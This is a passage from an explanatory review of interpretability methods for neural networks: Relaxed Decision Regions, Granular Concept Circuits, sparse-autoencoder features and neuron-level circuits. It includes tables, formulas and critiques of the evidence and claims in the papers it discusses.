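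Let aᵢ be the share of neighbors in which element i is on, and bᵢ the same share among the other images. The element contributes (1 − aᵢ) − (1 − bᵢ) = bᵢ − aᵢ if its required state is "on", and aᵢ − bᵢ if it is "off". The smaller of the two is −|aᵢ − bᵢ|, whatever other elements are selected. Selecting the t elements with the largest |aᵢ − bᵢ| therefore gives the minimum.

An element that is on in every neighbor and in 10% of other images scores 0.9. One that is on in nearly all images scores close to 0, however active it is. The sum also ignores redundancy. If two elements always switch on together, both can score 0.9, even though the second excludes no additional images. The selection is optimal for this objective, but another set of t elements might separate the group more sharply.

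The method took about 15 seconds on one graphics card to record the configurations of the 38,400 images in Mini-ImageNet for VGG19, and less than 2 seconds more to find a region.

### Recovering breeds from a network trained on cats and dogs

To measure whether the groups are meaningful, Chang and colleagues used the Oxford-Pet collection, which has 7,349 photographs of 37 breeds. They merged the breeds into two classes and trained three networks only to tell cats from dogs. Then they chose 50 random target images and measured purity, the share of images in each target's group that were of the same breed. All methods had to produce groups of equal size.

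One competing method was the concept activation vector (CAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. A CAV is a direction in a layer's activation space that separates examples of a concept from other images. A person normally has to collect the examples, so Chang and colleagues used the nearest neighbors instead. They then grouped the images whose activations aligned most closely with the CAV.

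| Purity (higher is better) | VGG19 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDR | 0.351 | 0.408 | 0.346 |
| CAV, from configuration neighbors | 0.314 | 0.387 | 0.323 |
| Nearest by configuration distance | 0.303 | 0.328 | 0.329 |
| Nearest by cosine distance | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.283 |
| RDR, from Euclidean neighbors | 0.241 | 0.252 | 0.303 |
| Nearest by Euclidean distance | 0.183 | 0.166 | 0.275 |

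With 37 breeds, random groups would score about 0.03. A purity of 0.35 to 0.41 is far above that, so the networks' activations carry information about breed even though their training did not require it. Still, most images in a typical group belong to a different breed from the target.

Much of the gain comes from the distance measure. On VGG19, replacing Euclidean with configuration distance raises purity from 0.183 to 0.303, and selecting elements raises it further to 0.351. The change of distance accounts for 71% of the improvement on VGG19, 67% on ResNet50 and 76% on MobileNetV2. Selection also helps by itself, because it improves the groups that start from Euclidean neighbors. But RDR's lead over CAV is only 0.02 to 0.04 when both start from configuration neighbors, and on MobileNetV2 the plain configuration neighbors were slightly less mixed in breed, as measured by entropy.

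Two other methods scored between 0.02 and 0.06, close to chance. One of them, Representative Interpretation, builds the largest region it can from images of one class. The classes here are just "cat" and "dog", so its low score reflects a different aim more than a failure.

Chang and colleagues also surveyed 22 people. After seeing some images from a region, 81.8% could pick out another member from five images of the same class, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In a comparison of groupings, 85.2% found the RDR groups clearer than those of other methods. When asked to describe one group, everyone mentioned airplanes and 59% also mentioned the sky. Without labels, people may disagree about which shared property defines a group, even when the group is coherent.

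The groups change with depth. The fourth layer of VGG19 grouped a picture of a lipstick with long objects of many kinds, while the sixteenth grouped it mostly with other lipsticks. Because each layer's region is computed separately, the comparison does not show which early elements feed which later ones. The laboratory turned to those connections in 2025 with Granular Concept Circuits.

### Whether typical examples reveal the network's reasoning

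A set of examples can summarize the data well without showing much about how the network reaches its answers. Chang and colleagues write that methods based on representative examples are not guaranteed to match the model's decision logic, and the works they cite include the laboratory's own 2021 paper on PTAP.

RDR offers a partial answer, because configurations determine which linear formula the network applies. Chang and colleagues compared the formulas for a target and its 30 nearest neighbors across two successive layers, and found that the formulas were more similar when neighbors were chosen by configuration distance than by the other measures. The mathematics largely predicts this result. The formulas are guaranteed to be identical only when all the relevant states match, but an RDR fixes 9 to 15 of them, so two images in the same region may differ in thousands of others. Even an identical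 formula can give different outputs, since the activations that go into it differ.

The objection matters most when someone uses the groups to explain a mistake. VGG19 classified a French bulldog as a Saluki, a slender breed of hound. Chang and colleagues repeated the selection with correctly labeled French bulldogs as the comparison images, to find elements whose states are unusual for the dog's true class. The resulting group contained animals with long, thin legs, and the units containing the selected elements were active on the legs. The researchers conclude that the legs caused the error. For some other mistakes, the groups agreed with reasons human annotators had recorded, such as an unusual pose or color.

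These explanations are plausible, but agreement with an annotator does not show what the network used. A direct test would switch off the selected elements and check whether the network's output changes from "Saluki" to "French bulldog", with randomly chosen elements as a control. Chang and colleagues report no such test, so their evidence does not meet Freiesleben's standard, which also requires an intervention.

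Other researchers also cluster activations from convolutional networks, but then score each cluster by its impact on the network's prediction (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2025, *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts*). The scores make it possible to tell which common patterns are important to the prediction.

A more radical solution is to build the prototypes into the classifier. In *ProtoTSNet* (2025), the network measures how similar parts of a recording are to a set of learned prototypes, and its last layer weights those similarities to score the classes, so the prototypes are part of the calculation. They are not always informative. With two prototypes for each of 15 classes of hand movement, some pairs covered essentially the same fragment of the same training recording. The approach also restricts how the network can be built, as Chang and colleagues point out, so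 it cannot explain an ordinary network that is already in use.

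## Connecting units into circuits, and the alternative of learned features

A circuit includes the connections between layers, unlike a Relaxed Decision Region. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) traces the term to Olah and colleagues, who in 2020 defined a circuit as a set of features in a network and the weighted connections between them. Researchers now also use the term for any group of a network's components with some of their connections.

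Choi's laboratory has developed a method that traces circuits from a single picture. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) look for a separate circuit for each concept in the picture, such as the sky, the flags and the clock in a photograph of a scoreboard.

### Earlier circuits in image classifiers

Researchers found the first circuits in image classifiers by hand, inspecting weights and activations unit by unit. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues automated much of this work in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024), which they first presented at a 2023 workshop. The user supplies a few example images of a concept, and the method scores connections between units by multiplying activations by gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in a unit would affect a later result. In the classifier InceptionV1, the method recovered every unit of a car circuit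 that Olah and colleagues had found by hand, along with other car detectors.

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) connect concepts instead of units. They collect images of one class, cut them into segments by clustering the network's activations, and cluster the segments again in each layer, treating each final cluster as a concept. To connect two concepts, they compute a concept activation vector (CAV) for the concept in the earlier layer, then measure whether moving that layer's activations in the CAV's direction brings the later layer's activations closer to the second concept. In a graph for the class "tow truck", wheels and patches of asphalt in one layer combine into "wheel on the road" in the next.

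VCC can represent a concept spread over many units, but it does not identify those units. The method of Rajaram and colleagues identifies them, but merges whatever the example images have in common into one circuit. Granular Concept Circuits (GCC) aims to return several circuits for one image, each made of the network's own units.

### How GCC builds a circuit

1. Find the root units, whose activations for the chosen image rank in the top 1% across all images.
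2. Set one root unit to zero and measure how much each unit in the next layer loses.
3. Connect the root to the next-layer units that pass thresholds on two scores.
4. Repeat from every unit added, until no unit in the following layer passes.

Each root produces its own circuit. The scoreboard photograph had 17 circuits, and a picture of a window screen had 11. Lowering the threshold for roots to the top 10% finds more concepts, but some are less relevant to the image.

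The Neuron Sensitivity Score measures dependence. Let aᵢ be the activation of next-layer unit i in a normal run, and âᵢ its activation when the source unit is zero:

dᵢ = max(0, aᵢ − âᵢ)

NSᵢ = dᵢ / (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

A unit can depend on a source without responding to anything similar. The Semantic Flow Score therefore takes the images that activate the source most and computes the share of them that are also among the target's top images. Suppose the next layer has four units, and each list contains ten images:

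| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation in the normal run | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Activation with the source at zero | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Drop, with negative values set to zero | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron Sensitivity Score | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Top images shared with the source | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Semantic Flow Score | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With a sensitivity threshold of 0.3, A and B pass. The threshold for semantic flow is the layer's average, here also 0.3, which A and C exceed. Only A passes both, so only A joins the circuit. B depends most on the source but is left out because it responds to different images.

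A statistical method sets the sensitivity threshold by modeling the largest scores in the layer and determining which are exceptional. The threshold for semantic flow is deliberately lenient, because a strict one could remove valid connections of polysemantic units. For example, if half of a unit's top images show dogs and half show violins, it can share at most half of them with a unit that responds only to dogs. But the average may be a very low threshold. If most pairs of units share no images, even one shared image can be enough to pass it.

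Kwon and colleagues also simplify by testing sources one at a time, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. If either of two sources alone can keep a target active, zeroing one changes little, and GCC may miss both connections.

Some of the connections it does find may be trivial. In the published ResNet50 circuits, the same unit number often recurs in successive blocks. Unit 861, for example, appears in four blocks of the third stage. ResNets add each block's input to its output, so a unit's activation mostly carries over to the unit with the same number in the next block. Such pairs tend to score highly on both measures even if the block computes nothing new from the concept. Kwon and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. However, the circuits also contain many connections between units with different numbers.

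Searching forward from active units can find concepts that several classes share, which is an advantage over searching backward from a class score. Kwon and colleagues found a circuit for a radiating pattern common to daisies and peacocks, and one for wheels on tanks, minibuses and moving vans. They wrote these descriptions themselves after looking at the images that activate the units.

### What happens when the circuits are removed

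To test whether the network relies on its circuits, Kwon and colleagues set their units to zero and recorded the logit, the network's raw score for a class before it converts scores into probabilities. They compared this with removing equal numbers of random units and of units outside the circuits. The table gives averages over 100 images:

| Average logit | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | VGG19 | MobileNetV3 | Average drop |
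|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 | – |
| Circuit units removed | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 | 8.61 |
| Random units removed | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 | 2.35 |
| Outside units removed | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 | 1.60 |

The last column is recalculated from the others. Kwon and colleagues print 1.74 there for the outside units, which may be a copying error, since their supplement gives the same figure for random removal in a different test. Their text also gives the drop in the ResNets as 8.67, but the two ResNet columns average 11.02. The corrections do not change the ranking. Removing the circuits does the most damage in all four networks, though the margin over random removal is much smaller in MobileNetV3.

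Kwon and colleagues also tested three vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and pass information between them. Here they measured accuracy because the networks' normalization can hide changes in logits. Removing the circuits lowered average accuracy from 73.57% to 39.72%, while random removal lowered it to 72.76%.

They conclude that the circuits are both faithful and complete. These terms have stricter definitions elsewhere, for example in Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Let m be the score of the intact network, m₀ the score with everything ablated, m_C the score with only the circuit left, and m_R the score with only the rest left:

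Faithfulness = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

Completeness = (m_R − m₀) / (m − m₀)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it scores as well alone as the intact network, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the network scores no better without it than the fully ablated network. If the intact network scores 10, the fully ablated one 2 and the circuit alone 8, faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.75.

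GCC's experiment is close to the completeness test. It does not measure faithfulness in this sense, because it removes only as many units outside the circuit as the circuit contains. A small loss shows that the removed units were dispensable, but not that the circuit would work without the rest of the network.

The two tests can give very different results. In 2025, Kim, Kim and colleagues applied both to vision transformers in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. They reversed the completeness score so that higher is better, and averaged over circuits of different sizes. One simple way of choosing units scored 95.2% on completeness, which tests the model with the circuit removed, compared with 81.0% for random units. On faithfulness, which tests the circuit alone, it scored 23.0%, slightly worse than the 24.9% for random units.

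Random removal is probably also too weak a comparison for GCC. The circuits start from units that are unusually active on the image, whereas many randomly chosen units are barely active on it, so zeroing them has little effect. Some of the damage may therefore come from removing strong activations, whether or not the units form a circuit. This is an inference from the design, and removing random units with similar activations from the same layers would test it.

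Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MICLIP* that the size of a unit's activation does not directly reflect its importance. If they are right, the choice of roots has a further problem, because a moderately active unit may matter a great deal, but GCC can include it only if a search from another unit reaches it.

Kwon and colleagues tested the connections separately, by removing and adding them in order of sensitivity in the last block of ResNet50. Removing high-ranked connections lowered performance and adding them raised it. Performance changed slightly more steeply with the earlier method of Rajaram and colleagues, so that method was somewhat better at ranking the connections that matter for the class. Kwon and colleagues reply that GCC builds circuits for individual concepts instead of one circuit tied to a class label, and that this extracts richer information from the network.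 This is reasonable, since the two methods have different aims, but the test does not measure how well GCC separates concepts.

In a survey of 33 participants, GCC's circuits scored 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the image, 4.0 for covering its diverse concepts and 4.45 for representing what several images share. Over 90% of participants found the connections appropriate, and 70% agreed that GCC captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than VCC. Kwon and colleagues suggest that relevance scored lowest because GCC also finds circuits for the background.

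### A dog mistaken for a soccer ball

Kwon and colleagues used GCC to study a picture of a schipperke, a small black dog, that ResNet50 had labeled as a soccer ball. They extracted the circuits in the network's last block, then zeroed or doubled the circuits' activations and tracked the logit for "schipperke". The laboratory's earlier explanation of a bulldog misclassified as a Saluki had involved no such intervention.

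Zeroing a circuit whose typical images resembled soccer balls raised this logit substantially. Of the amplifications tested, doubling a circuit associated with black objects and schipperkes raised it most. The network's output changed in the expected direction, which is better evidence than a visual resemblance between groups of images. But this is one example, and Kwon and colleagues do not report whether the network's answer changed to "schipperke" or how changing random units would have affected the output.

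In November 2025, KAIST announced the method as the "First Visualization of the Internal Structure Behind AI Decision-Making" in the headline of *How Does AI Think?*. This is inaccurate, since Olah and colleagues had published circuits in image classifiers five years earlier, and the GCC paper credits both VCC and Rajaram and colleagues with finding circuits. The paper claims only that GCC is the first method to identify circuits for specific visual concepts at a fine-grained level.

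KAIST also says the ablations directly demonstrated that a circuit recognizes its concept, but they show only that the output depends on the circuit's units. To show that a circuit recognizes the concept "flag", researchers would need to remove it and check that the network stops responding to flags but still responds to clocks.

### Replacing units with learned features

Circuits made of units are hard to interpret if the units are polysemantic. If two connected units each respond to five concepts, the connection between them could represent any of 25 pairs of concepts, as the LessWrong article *what are polysemantic neurons* points out.

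A common response is to stop using units and learn a new set of features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network trained to reproduce the activations of a layer from a longer list of features, very few of which may be active at once. In the version that Kim and colleagues use, x is the list of activations, z the list of features and x̂ the reconstruction:

z = TopK(W₁(x − b))

x̂ = W₂z + b

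TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Suppose a layer has two units, and three concepts produce the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Each unit responds to two concepts. An SAE with three features can give each concept its own feature. With k = 1, only one feature can be active, so the SAE will represent (1, 1) with the third concept's feature. This relies on concepts seldom occurring together, because an image containing the first two concepts would also produce (1, 1), and the SAE would wrongly represent it as the third.

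Training can also produce features that never become active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports many such features when the method was applied to the network's MLP layers. In some dictionaries with twice as many features as units, fewer than half of the features were active enough to interpret.

Kim and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of three vision transformers. In blind ratings, they and 16 non-experts found the features clearly more interpretable than the units in all layers. Circuits of features were also much more faithful:

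| Faithfulness (%) | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random units | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Best circuits of units | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Best circuits of features | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

Later work uses such features to change a network's behavior and to compare networks. *Inside the Visual Mind*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), traces circuits of SAE features in vision transformers and edits the concepts in them. These edits raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by 48.2% on WaterBirds, a test of whether a classifier relies on a bird's background. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues learn features jointly for pairs of vision models to find which parts of a circuit both models share.

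### Evidence for keeping the original units

Arora and colleagues, also at ICML 2026, argue that researchers gave up on units too early. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, on sentences where the verb must agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". For each circuit, they measured how strongly the model preferred the correct form of the verb.

Each block of a transformer contains an MLP, a small network that expands its input into many hidden activations and then compresses them into an output. Earlier comparisons with SAEs used this output. Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations instead, and needed circuits about a hundredth as large as those built from the output. When they also used a better method for estimating each unit's influence, about 200 hidden units gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching circuits with a similar number of SAE features.

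They suggest that the difference comes from the non-linear function, which acts on each hidden unit separately and so encourages concepts to align with single units. The compressed output has no such function. This explanation fits the result from *Network Dissection* that randomly rotating the units destroyed most of their concept detectors.

In another experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search found 257 influential units. Arora and colleagues picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named a different state's capital. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single unit could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

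These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, who worked with the residual stream, a running sum that every block takes as input and adds to. Like the compressed MLP output, the residual stream has no non-linear function acting on each unit separately. In transformers, GCC uses activations from the first layer of the MLP, close to where Arora and colleagues found units to work well. The convolutional networks it is applied to also use non-linear functions that act on each unit separately. The ICML result therefore indirectly supports the laboratory's focus on units, though it comes from language models and mainly from simple grammatical tasks. Using the original units also avoids the SAE's reconstruction error, which can leave part of the network's computation unexplained. But Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many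 units for a person to interpret easily.

Researchers can also build features from groups of units that tend to be active together. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) does this for the MLPs of three families of language models, and finds that these features steer the models' outputs better than SAE features do.

### Separating the meanings of one unit

Another option is to keep the unit but separate its meanings. A unit that responds to both dogs and violins probably receives its input from different earlier units in each case. *PURE* (2024) records how much each earlier unit contributes to the unit on the images that activate it most, then clusters these records. Each cluster represents one meaning with its own circuit. *PURE* clusters with k-means, so the user must choose the number of meanings in advance. *DUNE* (2026), unrelated to the laboratory's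 repair method for diffusion models of the same name, uses a clustering method that finds this number from the data, then constructs separate weights for each concept.

*SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), from Choi's laboratory, addresses the same problem by clustering the concepts that a unit responds to and determining the number of clusters automatically. The method does not depend on rules designed for one type of network, so the paper uses it to compare polysemantic units in convolutional networks and transformers, and at different depths within them.
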